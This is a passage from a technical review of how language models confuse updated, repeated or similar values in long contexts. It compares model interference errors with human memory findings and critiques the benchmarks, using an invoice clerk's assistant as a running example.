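A model could also link items by position. It might identify invoice 1057 as the seventeenth in the session and then retrieve the seventeenth total. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, devised a way to tell such methods apart. They give the model a text in which Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and ask what Tim loves. They also give it a second text, in which Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and ask about Ann. Just before the model retrieves its answer to the first question, they replace its internal state at the last token with the corresponding state from the second text.

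The new answer shows what information that state contained. If the model answers "jam", the state held a position, because Ann came second in the other text and jam is second in this one. If it answers "ale", the state held the name Ann, and if it answers "pie", the state held a pointer to the answer itself.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues found all three methods in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. In lists of 20 groups, each linking three items, Gemma 2 2B relied on position for groups at the beginning and end. In the middle, position determined only about 20 per cent of its answers, and many of the others were items close to the indicated position. The three methods combined reproduced the model's answer probabilities with a similarity of 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.44 for position alone.

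The clerk's error suggests a mix-up between similar invoice numbers rather than between nearby positions. The wrong total, $1,840, belongs to invoice 1047, which is ten places from 1057 in the session but has a very similar number. A mix-up of positions would more probably have returned the total of invoice 1056 or 1058, which are next to 1057. A pattern over many errors could confirm this, but one error is not enough.

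### How a model tells the latest value from older ones

In the tests by Gur-Arieh and colleagues, every name and object was different, so no key received a new value. An update makes the problem harder. Once the supplier has corrected the total of invoice 1057, the invoice number matches both $2,315 and $2,290. The model needs other information to distinguish them, such as their order or the word "corrected".

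The attention formula has no term for "latest", so order can affect the result only through the scores. Many current models encode position by rotating the query and the addresses through angles that depend on where each token is. *When Context Changes* shows that in a one-layer model with this encoding, the scores of two otherwise identical statements differ by a sum of waves that rise and fall with distance, so the more recent statement can score higher or lower than the older one. Even if it scores highest, several old values can together receive more attention, as the rivals did in the worked example.

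Chattaraj and Raj conclude from their 39 models that attention inherently protects early items at the expense of recent ones, but they leave to future work whether this asymmetry comes from the architecture or from training. The attention formula supports the more cautious position, because it favours neither early nor late items until training has shaped the scores.

Training may also teach a model a rule other than recency. In *Shortcut Before Circuit*, Liao and Liang (2026) trained 75 small transformers of 26 million parameters each on sequences in which a key receives a new value. The old value always appeared several times and the new one once, so "take the latest" and "take the rarest" gave the same answer. All 75 models reached at least 99.9 per cent accuracy.

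To separate the rules, Liao and Liang edited the test sequences so that the old value appeared once and the new one several times, with the new value still last. They then measured how often this moved a model towards the old value, as the rarity rule predicts. In one training setting, three models that differed only in their random starting point moved that way in 10, 48 and 98 per cent of sequences. Their accuracy on ordinary sequences had not revealed this difference.

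These models are too small to show which rule a commercial assistant uses, but the same ambiguity exists in the clerk's session. The old total appears twice, in the invoice and in the assistant's reply, and the correction appears once. An assistant that picked the rarer figure would appear to understand corrections, but it would give the old total once the new one had been repeated more often. A test of updating therefore needs some cases in which the latest value is also the most frequent one.

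A correct link to the latest value at the moment of the update may not last. *When Context Changes* tested this in Pythia-160M, a small model, by replacing the address of the latest value with one from a successful run. This corrected 93 per cent of failures when the question came immediately after the update, but only 9 per cent when the rest of the conversation, including another mention of the old value, came first.

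### Errors after attention has found the target

A high attention share doesn't guarantee a right answer. Gong (2026) studied this in *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* using the N-back task, in which people or models see a series of letters and report whether each one matches the letter N places earlier. Gong tested 15 models with 70 million to 14 billion parameters, all from the older Pythia, GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 families.

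When a model missed a true match, its most important heads had usually attended to the right letter. They had attended elsewhere in 16 per cent of these misses with N = 2, and in 7 to 8 per cent with N = 3 or 4. In many of the misses where they attended to the right letter, the heads' output already favoured the wrong answer. In the rest, their output favoured the right answer, but later layers did not preserve it.

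False matches followed a different pattern. When the current letter had appeared one place too early or too late, the heads usually attended to that copy. The model's internal state still contained the information needed to reject it. With N = 2, a simple classifier reading that state identified the letter as misplaced in 95 per cent of these errors.

Gong then compared how two interventions changed d′, a measure of how well a model separates matches from non-matches. Concentrating the attention of the three main heads raised d′ by a median of only 0.05. Removing half of the information about which letters the other items were, while leaving the target intact, raised it by 0.60. For comparison, the median d′ was 0.91 with N = 4. Gong's explanation is that many heads in many layers bring in information about the other letters, so sharpening a few heads removes little of it.

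Gao and colleagues also tried sharpening attention in Llama 3.1 8B by lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how concentrated attention is, from 1 to 0.9. Accuracy fell at every proportion of hard distractors. They point out that the model was trained at the original temperature.

Gong's N-back task poses a different problem from the one in *When Context Changes*, so its results need not conflict with the finding there that attention drifts towards old values. In the N-back task, the model has to decide whether two letters match, while a question about a changed preference requires it to select one of several stored answers. In both studies, the right information is often still present when the model answers wrongly. In Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, a classifier that read the final internal state gave the current preference an average probability of more than 80 per cent even when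 the model answered with an old one. That shows the information was present, though not that the model could use it.

Averaging over heads can hide opposite effects. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* reports that removing one head from Gemma 2 2B increased the target's lead over a competing value, while removing another reduced it. Testing a single head is also difficult because its attention weights always add up to one, so blocking its attention to irrelevant text increases its attention to the remaining text. *The Intrusion Pathway* (2026), which identifies heads that contribute less to the right answer when they attend to irrelevant text, therefore tests these two changes both separately and together.

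### Where the analogy with human memory stops

In some theories, people retrieve a word from memory by matching its features to cues. Attention works similarly. In *A Language Model with Limited Memory Capacity Captures Interference*, Timkey and Linzen (2023) compare the query to the cues and the tokens' addresses to the features of stored items. Cue matching explains some errors people make in reading. For example, readers find "The drawer with the knife cut the bread" more plausible than "The drawer with the handle cut the bread", because a knife fits the cue "something that can cut".

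In the theories that Timkey and Linzen discuss, people can make only one or two retrievals per word. The smallest GPT-2 model has 144 attention heads, which amounts to 144 retrievals per token. Timkey and Linzen built a network with a single head to get closer to the human limit, and it reproduced interference effects from an experiment on readers. Because it has a similar limit, this network is better evidence than a large model for the analogy between attention and human memory retrieval.

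Attention also differs from SAM in what it returns. SAM's search selects one memory at a time and can start again if that memory yields no answer. An attention head returns a weighted mixture of everything it attends to, and later layers have to turn the mixture into an answer. Gong's results suggest that other items still interfere during this later processing, whereas SAM's recovery step depends only on the strength of the selected memory.

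In SAM, successful recall also strengthens a memory, which makes it a stronger competitor next time. Answering a question doesn't change the earlier text in a language model's context, but it can have a similar effect because the answer adds another copy of the figure it states.

Similar errors don't prove that people and models fail for the same reason. In Gong's tests with N = 2, models wrongly reported a match for 79 per cent of letters that were one place off, but for only 4 per cent of other non-matching letters. People make the same kind of mistake. Gong interprets this as a bottleneck that models share with human working memory, but could examine the internal workings only of the models. For people, the comparison relies on their errors and on theories of what causes them.

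## What the wrong answers reveal, and how models differ from people

The type of wrong answer helps narrow down its cause. Suppose the supplier has corrected the total of invoice 1057 from $2,315 to $2,290, and the clerk asks for the current total.

| Answer | Type of error | Possible causes | Next check |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2,315 | Same-key intrusion | The old total competed with the new one, or the model misread which one the clerk wanted | Ask for both totals in order |
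| $1,840 | Cross-key intrusion | The model matched the question to the wrong invoice | Add a detail that only invoice 1057 has |
| $2,390 | Invented value | A copying error, a calculation or a guess | Search the whole input for the figure, including earlier replies |
| No total | Missing answer | An output limit, an unexpected format or a refusal | Read the raw answer and find out why it ended |

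The same type of error can have different causes. *SAGE* (2026), which describes a memory system for AI agents, traces two outdated answers. In one, a user had finished five issues of National Geographic, but the system answered three because its search never reached the latest conversation. Only the other error can be interference. In that case, the search found both the old and new values and ranked the new one higher, but the model still gave the old one.

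A tester also needs to know how often guessing would produce each type of error. Before the correction, each of the clerk's invoices has only one total, so a model that picks a wrong total at random must take it from another invoice, which is a cross-key intrusion. Several of the results below look different after accounting for guessing.

### Near misses, older values and invented ones

Wang and Sun divided each stream of updates into 11 equal parts and recorded which part each wrong answer came from. They describe three stages. With few updates, errors were rare and were usually values from just before the right one. With more updates, errors spread to much older values, and a small but growing share were values that appeared nowhere in the stream. With very many updates, models increasingly invented values, although a substantial share of errors still came from the first few updates.

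Chattaraj and Raj classified about 15,000 wrong answers from 54 models, including 15 that hadn't completed every level of the test.

| Type of error | Question about the first value | Question about the last value |
|---|---|---|
| Same-key intrusion | 46.0% | 56.1% |
| Missing answer | 50.8% | 42.5% |
| Cross-key intrusion | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| Invented value | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Nearly right value | 1.8% | 0.7% |

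The two studies differ on invented values, possibly because they count them differently. Chattaraj and Raj put nearly correct values in a separate category. Wang and Sun have no such category, so they may have counted a misspelt value as invented.

Which errors were classified may matter more. Chattaraj and Raj discarded every run in which their program found answers for less than half the keys, which would remove many of the runs in which a model had broken down, as in Wang and Sun's third stage. With 46 keys and at least five runs per level, the reported accuracies also imply at least 14,000 wrong answers about first values from the 39 complete models alone, but Chattaraj and Raj classified only 5,409 and don't explain how they chose them. Applying both sets of rules to the same raw answers would show how much of the disagreement comes from how the errors were counted.

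Missing answers are also hard to interpret. Chattaraj and Raj compare missing answers about first values to memories that later ones have overwritten, but the first values are still in the context. A simpler possibility is that the model hit an output limit before finishing its list of 46 answers, as Wang and Sun's reasoning models did. In that case the missing keys would all be at the end of the list. If they are scattered through it, the model skipped them or wrote them in a form the program couldn't read. About 9 per cent of the missing answers about last values were explicit refusals.

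Chattaraj and Raj also measured where intrusions came from, on a scale from 0 for the first value to 1 for the last. With three values per key, the average position was 0.72 for questions about the first value and 0.12 for questions about the last. They see these as opposite biases, but the 0.72 is no evidence of a preference for late values. A wrong answer about the first value can only be the second value, at 0.5, or the third, at 1, so choosing between them at random would average 0.75.

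For questions about the last value, random choice would average 0.25, so 0.12 suggests a preference for the first value. This seems to conflict with the near misses in Wang and Sun's first stage, but a single small model may be responsible. Llama 3.2 1B scored only 1.0 out of 188 for endurance on last values, so it must have got nearly all of them wrong even with three values per key. If each model counts equally, it produced about two fifths of the 39 models' errors at that level. It got 74 per cent of the first values right, so it may have given the first value whichever one the question asked for.

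### Is proactive interference always stronger in models?

All 39 models with complete results scored higher for first values than for last values, by an average of 69.5 points on the 188-point scale. The gap ranged from 8 points for Claude Opus 4.5 to 164 for o1, and Claude models had the five smallest gaps. All 39 are transformers, so the wide range suggests that training or answer format matters as well as architecture.

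Some of the figures can't be right. GPT-5 has an endurance score of 186.4 for first values but an accuracy of only 38 per cent with 300 values per key. If accuracy is interpolated linearly between the tested levels, a model with that result could score at most 182.2, even if it got everything right up to 200 values per key. Five models from three companies all score exactly 162.5, which is unlikely when every run uses new words. Llama 3.2 3B got no first values right with three values per key and 76 per cent right with 300, the reverse of what interference would cause.

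These problems probably don't change the direction of the result in most models, but they make small differences between models unreliable. They also weaken the argument that the two kinds of interference have separate mechanisms. Chattaraj and Raj base this argument partly on the weak correlation between the two scores (r = 0.21), but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from −0.11 to 0.49, so the true correlation could be moderate. They also cite the finding that model size predicts only the score for first values, but that finding relies on the doubtful size estimates for commercial models. They acknowledge that a single mechanism with two bottlenecks could produce the same results.

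With 200 or more values per key, accuracy for last values varied from very high to near zero between runs, which points to another problem. Chattaraj and Raj suggest that attention settles on only the early or only the recent values. But if this happened independently for each key, the model would get some keys right and others wrong within the same run. With 46 keys and an average accuracy of 50 per cent, most runs would then score between 35 and 65 per cent. Something must make the keys in a run succeed or fail together, such as a misread question, a wrong rule applied to the whole list, or an answer that breaks off.

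The comparison between first and last values also isn't symmetrical. The streams appear to begin with one value for each of the 46 keys, before any updates. If so, the first 46 entries contain all the first values and nothing else, while the last values are scattered among older ones. In a long shuffled stream, a reader would have to go back about 200 entries from the end to find all 46 last values, and about three quarters of those entries would be old values. The first of 300 values is therefore easier to pick out, whatever the direction of interference. The comparison would be fairer if the stream ended with one final update for each key.

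### Do models reverse the human pattern?

Chattaraj and Raj say their result reverses the human pattern, in which retroactive interference is stronger. But that pattern depends on delay, and they note that a long period of earlier learning can shift it towards proactive interference. A model answers immediately after reading the stream, so the closest human equivalent is an immediate test. However, the classic experiments taught people two answers per cue, while a model in this test has up to 299 old values for each key. People might also show more proactive interference after that much earlier learning.

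In *M3Eval*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (June 2026) joined two similar videos and asked people and models the same questions about one of them. The target video came second in the test of proactive interference and first in the test of retroactive interference. People answered 95 per cent of questions correctly when the target came second and 75 per cent when it came first, so retroactive interference was stronger in people.

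The target's position had no consistent effect across the models. Five of the nine systems did worse with the target first, as people did, and four did worse with it second. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 64 per cent with the target second and 55 per cent with it first, and GPT-5.4 scored 44 and 40 per cent. The percentages correspond to 55 questions, so the gaps are only five questions for Gemini and two for GPT-5.4, and could be due to chance.

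Huang and colleagues conclude that most of the models' errors come from the competing video, but two of the three wrong options in each question came from that video, so guessing would pick one of them in 67 per cent of errors. Gemini did so in 65 per cent of its errors when the target video came second and 68 per cent when it came first. It may have failed to understand or find the right scene, without being particularly drawn to the other video. A control with an unrelated second video would help to separate these explanations.

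The two studies' explanations are also incompatible. Chattaraj and Raj suggest that attention favours early text, while Huang and colleagues suggest that it reaches all parts of a video equally. Neither group tested its explanation by changing the models' attention. The evidence so far supports a strong advantage for first values in long streams of word pairs, but not a general reversal of the pattern seen in human memory.

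### When the value belongs to something else

Cross-key intrusions were probably rare in the word streams because each key had its own category of values, unlike the clerk's totals.

Song, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *The Right Source Is Not Enough*, tested two speech models with values that fit either key. For example, one recording says a woman's suitcase is green and another says her backpack is white. The model answers a separate question about each object, choosing from the same four colours each time. In a second version, the backpack is yellow, so only the answer about the backpack should change.

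When the question was about the unchanged object, MOSS-Audio-8B chose the other object's value in 15 per cent of 4,096 cases and MiMo-Audio-7B did so in 5 per cent. In one case, MOSS answered "orange" for both an orange backpack and a purple suitcase. If the test had included only the backpack question, this would have counted as a success. The clerk could run an equivalent test by asking about invoices 1047 and 1057 in separate copies of the same conversation and counting a success only if both totals are right.

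Song and colleagues also kept the number of recordings at nine and replaced neutral ones with recordings that named a particular wrong option. Each extra mention raised that option's score relative to the right one, but hardly changed the scores of other wrong options. A general effect of length wouldn't favor one wrong answer over the others.

The question's format also affected how often the models gave the other object's value. In 2,048 matched cases, MiMo gave it 22 times when answering freely and 94 times when choosing from a list. For MOSS, the numbers were 151 and 175. People usually show interference more clearly in recall than in recognition, but testers shouldn't assume that models do too, and should use the format that the assistant's users will see.

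A model that makes a cross-key intrusion may still have kept track of which value belongs to which object. Song and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the models' internal states to identify the relevant recording and the option that matched each recording. All the classifiers were right in 79 per cent of MOSS's cross-key intrusions and 94 per cent of MiMo's. Gong found the same in text models, whose internal states often still showed that a matching letter was in the wrong place.

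### The fan effect in models

People take longer to judge a fact when its person or place also appears in many other facts, which is known as the fan effect. Roberts, Moore and colleagues (2024) were the first to test language models for it, in *Large Language Model Recall Uncertainty is Modulated by the Fan Effect*. They gave two open models, Mistral and SOLAR, 26 facts such as "The nurse is in the studio" and asked whether a particular person was in a particular place.

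The study measured probabilities instead of response times. When the fact was not on the list, the models gave a lower probability to "absent" if the person appeared in more of the other facts. When the fact was on the list, the number of other facts about the person had no significant effect. This makes sense for a model that can look back at the text, because finding a matching sentence settles the question, while not finding one leaves some doubt. The study did not show that the lower probabilities led to more errors.

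Cao and colleagues did find more errors. In the revised version of their study, GPT-4.1 read 980 pairs of made-up objects and locations, with each object and location appearing in 1 to 20 pairs. It then judged those pairs and 980 false ones that recombined the same names. The researchers repeated this five times with new names.

GPT-4.1 recognised 97 per cent of the true pairs when each name occurred once and 99 per cent when it occurred 20 times. Over the same range, the share of false pairs it accepted rose from 17 to 53 per cent. A test with only true pairs would not have revealed this problem. The clerk would therefore also need to ask about false combinations, such as whether invoice 1057 came to $1,840.

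The result also limits the comparison with ACT-R, the theory of memory in which a cue's links weaken as more facts share that cue. ACT-R predicts that evidence for true pairs weakens as the number of facts grows, but in GPT-4.1 that evidence stayed strong. Cao and colleagues think the result fits better with a theory in which familiarity adds up over all stored items. In that theory, a false pair seems more familiar because both of its names have occurred often.

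Some of the errors may also come from the test itself. GPT-4.1 judged all 1,960 pairs in one growing context, and each question mentioned the names again. The share of false pairs it accepted rose from 13 per cent near the start to 65 per cent near the end. Because the questions were in random order, this rise did not bias the comparison between the levels, but asking each question in a separate context would show how large the fan effect is without the earlier questions.

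People show part of the same pattern. In a 1983 experiment by Reder and Ross, people accepted more false statements as the number of facts per name increased, from 9 per cent with one fact to 22 per cent with four, but their recognition of true statements did not fall consistently. In a 1977 experiment by Wickelgren and Corbett, recognition of true pairs also fell, from 98 to 90 per cent, when the number increased from one to two.

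### What a comparison with people requires

Wang and Sun write that they compared models with people on the same retrieval task, but they report no results from people. They base their claim that human accuracy levels off on earlier experiments with at most 20 updates, so they have no human data to compare with the models' results at 400 updates.

In *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026) gave 50 adults and nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, the same ten memory tasks. In one task, participants read a story about people moving between cities and, after every two statements, answered a question about who lived where. The models were nearly perfect on all ten tasks, unlike the human participants. Every model could repeat lists of up to 20 digits, while people managed 6.9 on average.

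These results contradict the idea that people find updating easy and models find it hard. They are compatible with Wang and Sun's results, because the tasks were far shorter than a stream with hundreds of updates per key. People had to answer from memory, while the models had the text in their context. A clerk who can scroll back through the conversation would probably do much better than one who can't. Anyone reporting a human baseline for an assistant should therefore state whether people could see the text. Letting people see it makes the comparison fairer when deciding whether to trust the assistant with a task, but testing them from memory is better for comparing theories of memory.

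Results on the N-back task depend heavily on the models and material used. The models Gong tested had at most 14 billion parameters and got steadily worse as they had to compare letters further apart, with the median d′ falling from 2.57 at one step to 0.52 at six. The newer models in the study with 50 people were nearly perfect at up to three steps. When Huang and colleagues used video clips instead of letters, the models' accuracy fell as the sequence grew longer, but not as the clips to compare moved further apart. For people, distance mattered more than the length of the sequence.

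Cao and colleagues also tested two classic effects in word lists. People remember the beginning and end of a list best, but GPT-4.1 recognised every word in 12-word lists, so the test could not measure any effect of position. People also often falsely remember a word closely related to those on a list, such as "sleep" after "bed", "rest" and "tired". GPT-4.1 accepted 11 per cent of such words, compared with 5 per cent of other absent words. Two smaller open models accepted none of the related words.

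| Finding in people | In models | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Old answers intrude on newer ones | Shared, but much weaker in some newer models | Wang and Sun; Chattaraj and Raj |
| Retroactive interference is often stronger on an immediate test | Reversed in long word streams; no clear direction with videos | Chattaraj and Raj; Huang and colleagues |
| The balance between the two directions changes with delay | Not tested; Roberts and colleagues suggest using irrelevant text as a stand-in for time | None yet |
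| Interference levels off after a few updates (disputed in people) | No levelling off in 35 models with up to 400 updates | Wang and Sun |
| More facts per name lead people to accept more false combinations | Shared by GPT-4.1 | Cao and colleagues |
| More facts per name slow people's responses | Response time not tested; lower confidence about absent facts in two models | Roberts and colleagues |
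| Items one place away from the target cause most N-back errors | Shared by models with up to 14 billion parameters | Gong |
| People can repeat only about seven digits | Not shared, with up to 20 digits | Wang, Tomlin and colleagues |
| The beginning and end of a list are easiest to remember | Not found in 12-word lists, which were too easy to show it | Cao and colleagues |
| People falsely remember related words | Weak in GPT-4.1, absent in two smaller models | Cao and colleagues |

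## Runs of near-duplicate requests in one conversation

Most of the tests so far put all the material into one message and ask a question at the end. In the clerk's session, each invoice comes with its own request, and the assistant answers it before the next one arrives. After twenty invoices, the context holds twenty nearly identical requests and twenty replies in the same form. These can compete at retrieval, but a model can also fail in other ways in a conversation, such as by repeating its own mistakes or holding on to an answer it gave too early.

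### The MRCR test

MRCR (multi-round co-reference resolution) tests retrieval from a long conversation with repeated requests. Reid and colleagues introduced it in 2024, according to *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026), and OpenAI later published its own version. In an artificial conversation, a user asks for poems, essays and other short texts. Several requests are identical, such as "write a poem about tapirs", but each gets a different poem. At the end, the user asks for one of these poems by its number. In an example from Stanford CRFM's *HELM Long Context* (2025), the model has to return the second poem about tapirs, preceded by the random string aYooSG8CQg.

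An answer without the random string scores zero. Otherwise, a program compares the answer with the right poem and gives a score between 0 and 1, which is twice the number of matching characters divided by the total number of characters in both texts. A wrong poem still scores above zero because any two English poems have some runs of letters in common. If wrong poems scored 0.1 on average, a mean score of 0.74 would mean the model returned the right poem about 71 per cent of the time. A tester who keeps the raw answers can compare each one with all the poems about tapirs. The closest match shows whether an error was an intrusion and, if so, which poem it came from.

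OpenAI's version has two, four or eight identical requests per conversation. *Randomized YaRN Improves Length Generalization for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) describes these as distractors, but Arjmandi counts the target among them, so a conversation with eight requests has seven distractors. A sample item in *OpenAI MRCR*, a documentation page for the testing tool EvalScope, has two identical requests in a conversation of 772 messages and about 146,000 tokens. The other messages include writing requests, such as one for a social media post about force, so the filler also resembles the target in form.

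OpenAI's latest scores, published in its September 2026 model announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, are for conversations with eight identical requests. GPT-6 Astra scored 100.0 per cent in conversations of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 96.3 per cent in those of 512,000 to a million. The older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 91.5 and 73.8 per cent. The announcement gives no MRCR scores for Claude or Gemini models, though it compares them with both OpenAI models on other tests. Each score is the model's best at any effort setting, so an assistant that reasons less before answering may do worse.

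GPT-5.6 Sol's drop of nearly 18 points could come from the greater length or from the additional writing requests on other subjects. It can't come from additional identical requests, because there were eight at both lengths. GPT-6 Astra's perfect score means that seven competing requests don't necessarily cause errors, even in a conversation of several hundred thousand tokens. But a good MRCR score doesn't guarantee success with changing data. In *When Context Changes*, GPT-5.6 Sol answered only 9 of 40 questions about long operation logs correctly.

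A low score also does not necessarily indicate interference if software has shortened the conversation. When Arjmandi cut MRCR conversations to a quarter of their length by removing the middle, the request and its reply remained in only 26 per cent of cases. Sonnet 4.6's score fell by 66 points and Opus 4.7's by 57.

### Counting to the sixth poem

If a conversation contains eight poems about tapirs and the user asks for the sixth, only its place in the conversation distinguishes it from the other seven. The model has to find the identical requests, put them in order and count. If it miscounts, it may return the fifth or seventh poem, and the error looks like any other intrusion.

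Counting can also make another task harder. In *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models*, Gupta, Liu and Zou (2026) had five open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters count keywords while solving a problem. Average accuracy fell by about six percentage points on mathematics problems, four on analogies and two on questions about a chain of linked statements. The models counted keywords rather than requests, so this is only indirect evidence about MRCR.

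A tester can remove the need to count by identifying the poem by a detail no other poem contains, such as "the one in which the tapir crosses a river", or by asking for the first or last poem. Another control keeps the counting but weakens the competition between poems by using a conversation with only eight poems, each about a different animal, in which the user asks for "the sixth poem". If the model often returns the fifth or seventh here too, its errors with eight tapir poems may largely be counting errors.

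The clerk doesn't have to count, because the number 1057 identifies the invoice. MRCR is closer to asking for several drafts of the same letter and then wanting to go back to the second.

### The cost of keeping the model's own replies

MRCR supplies the earlier replies, but in a real session the assistant writes them itself, and some may be wrong. Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, measured how much keeping these replies in the context hurts performance. The first experiment used 48 school mathematics problems, each split into four to nine pieces that the user revealed one at a time. It compared a context containing both the user's messages and the model's replies with one containing only the user's messages.

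| Model | Problems solved with earlier replies | Problems solved without them | Difference in success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 33 of 48 | 43 of 48 | 0.21 |
| Llama-4 Scout | 41 of 48 | 46 of 48 | 0.10 |
| Mistral-7B | 3 of 48 | 17 of 48 | 0.29 |

The difference for Llama-4 Scout could be due to chance. At the last turn, Mistral-7B often replied that it needed more information, although it had everything by then. It had given the same reply at earlier turns, so it may have been continuing a pattern rather than retrieving the wrong figure. Leaving out the replies also shortened the context and changed the position of the user's messages, so the content of the replies may not explain the whole difference. Each conversation contained only one problem, so no similar requests competed with it.

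Şenol's second experiment is closer to the clerk's work. It used 100-turn dialogues about a budget ledger, warehouse stock, laboratory containers or project milestones. At each turn, the user reported changes, such as a delivery or a correction, and asked about the current state. Şenol adjusted the difficulty for each model beforehand so that the model would get some questions right and some wrong.

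When given the full history, the models answered about 60 per cent of the questions correctly in the first five turns but only about 10 per cent after turn 20. In a second version, the model received only the current message and a verified state summary, which was a short record of the current values that a program had calculated exactly. Each model completed 30 dialogues in each version.

| Model | Full history, turns 1–5 | Full history, turns 6–20 | Full history, turns 21–100 | Verified state summary, turns 21–100 |
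|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.61 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.65 |
| Llama-3 70B | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.11 | 0.69 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.61 | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.71 |

The collapse also occurred in dialogues whose questions stayed easy, so harder questions can't explain it. In the easy dialogues, accuracy over turns 21 to 100 was 0.10 to 0.14 with the full history and 0.82 to 0.86 with the summary.

The summary removes several possible causes of the collapse at once. It shortens the context from tens of thousands of tokens to a few hundred by turn 100, and it leaves out the old values and the model's earlier errors. Şenol therefore doesn't attribute the collapse to any one of these causes. The summary also reduces the arithmetic. A model with the full history may have to add up dozens of deliveries and transfers to work out how many crates are in a warehouse, but the summary already includes the total.

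Such a collapse requires little interference. If a model updates its previous answer at every turn and makes a lasting mistake in 10 per cent of turns, the probability that its answer is still right after 20 turns is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent. The real dialogues ask about different items, so mistakes don't always carry over in this way. A tester should still check whether a wrong answer follows correctly from an earlier wrong one before attributing it to competition between old values.

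The three models are also small or old by the standards of late 2026. During calibration, even the hardest questions were too easy for the newer Gemma 4 31B, and Şenol concludes that testing frontier models would require harder material. The benefit of the verified summary is better established than the cause of the collapse. A summary the model writes itself would probably help less.

### When earlier mistakes lead to new ones

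Carrying a wrong total forward is different from self-conditioning, in which earlier errors make a model more likely to commit new ones. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, designed a test that separates the two. The model receives a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with numbers. At each turn, the user names a word, and the model adds its number to a running total. A turn counts as correct whenever the model adds the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong.

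Accuracy per turn still fell as the conversation grew. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier replies with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors. With only correct replies in the history, smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, which suggests that the longer context itself had some effect. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, remained nearly perfect. Errors in the history lowered accuracy at turn 100 even in the large models, and a larger share of errors lowered it further.

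By turn 100, a model with a corrected history has 99 almost identical requests in its context and 99 values for the running total, of which only the last is current. The other 98 are rivals in the strict sense, yet the large models made almost no errors. But retrieval is easy in this test because the current total is always in the latest reply, just before the new request. The test shows that a long run of similar requests isn't harmful by itself, but it doesn't show that a model could find a figure from the middle of the run.

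Sinha and colleagues suggest that self-conditioning comes from the same tendency that lets models learn from examples in the context. A model that learns how to do a task from its correct replies may also learn to make errors from its wrong ones. Alibaba's Qwen3 models didn't self-condition when they reasoned before answering, even if every earlier reply was wrong. Their written reasoning didn't refer to the earlier totals, which may be why the errors had no effect. Reinforcement learning, which rewards models for correct results, may also have made them less likely to continue a pattern.

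For the clerk's assistant, self-conditioning would mean that wrong totals for invoices 1043 and 1049 make an error about invoice 1057 more likely, even if the new answer repeats neither total. Interference predicts more specifically that the wrong answer will be a figure from another invoice.

### Answers given too early

A model can also commit to an answer before it has all the information. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models, from Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, the same tasks in two forms. Either the user stated the whole task in a single message, or a simulated user revealed it piece by piece. The tasks included writing code, solving mathematics problems and summarising documents.

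Laban and colleagues found that average performance fell from 90 to 65 per cent when models received information in pieces over several turns, even though a model could attempt an answer at every turn and only its best attempt counted. They also found that models made assumptions about missing details, proposed complete solutions too soon and then relied too heavily on them.

The same models could often still solve the task. Laban and colleagues ran each conversation ten times. A model's 90th-percentile score was 15 per cent lower than with a single message, and the gap between its 90th- and 10th-percentile scores more than doubled. A tester who runs each conversation only once could therefore mistake a bad run for an inability to do the task, or miss the problem altogether.

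Performance fell even in two-turn conversations, which can have only one earlier reply, so the loss doesn't require a long run of near-duplicate requests. The study's newest models date from 2025, and its results don't show how common premature answers are in current assistants.

A premature answer can cause interference later. Suppose the clerk asks for the total of invoice 1057 before mentioning a delivery charge, and the assistant gives a total without it. Once the clerk mentions the charge, the early total is a second value for the same invoice. If the assistant repeats it, the error could come from interference between the two figures or from a tendency to repeat its own earlier answers. A tester can run one version of the conversation in which the assistant asks for the missing charge instead of giving a total, and another in which a colleague gives the same early total. If the assistant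 repeats the colleague's figure as often as its own, the error doesn't depend on the assistant having given the figure itself.

### Similar problems in the same prompt

Gupta and colleagues used prompts that each contained one problem to solve and several to ignore. They kept the number of problems to ignore the same and changed only how closely these resembled the target, using 200 problems of each type. In mathematics, for example, the more similar problems had the same topic as the target but required a different operation.

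More similar problems lowered accuracy in mathematics and especially in analogies. In the analogy task, the model had to work out a rule from examples, and the other problems contained examples of different rules. Similarity did not lower accuracy when the model had to follow a chain of linked statements, because the names in the question identified the right chain. Both results fit the earlier finding that a distinctive cue protects a model from similar text.

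Mixing the problems together had a larger effect. The table gives average accuracy across the five models. The three versions differ only in the order of their statements.

| Task | Original order | Statements shuffled within each problem | Statements shuffled across problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 89.5% | 76.3% | 55.1% |
| Linked statements | 97.9% | 95.4% | 83.7% |
| Analogies | 49.7% | 29.0% | 18.5% |

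In mathematics, accuracy fell by 13 points when the statements within each problem were out of order, and by another 21 when the problems were also mixed together. Length can't explain the drop because it didn't change. When problems are mixed, a model has to match each statement to its problem before it can solve any of them. The clerk would create a similar difficulty by sending the supplier names for five invoices, then their delivery charges, then their discounts.

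These were single prompts with no earlier replies, and the models were small. Similarity could have a larger effect in a conversation if the replies repeat the competing figures, or a smaller one if the boundaries between turns help the model keep the problems apart.

### When a history of the same task helps

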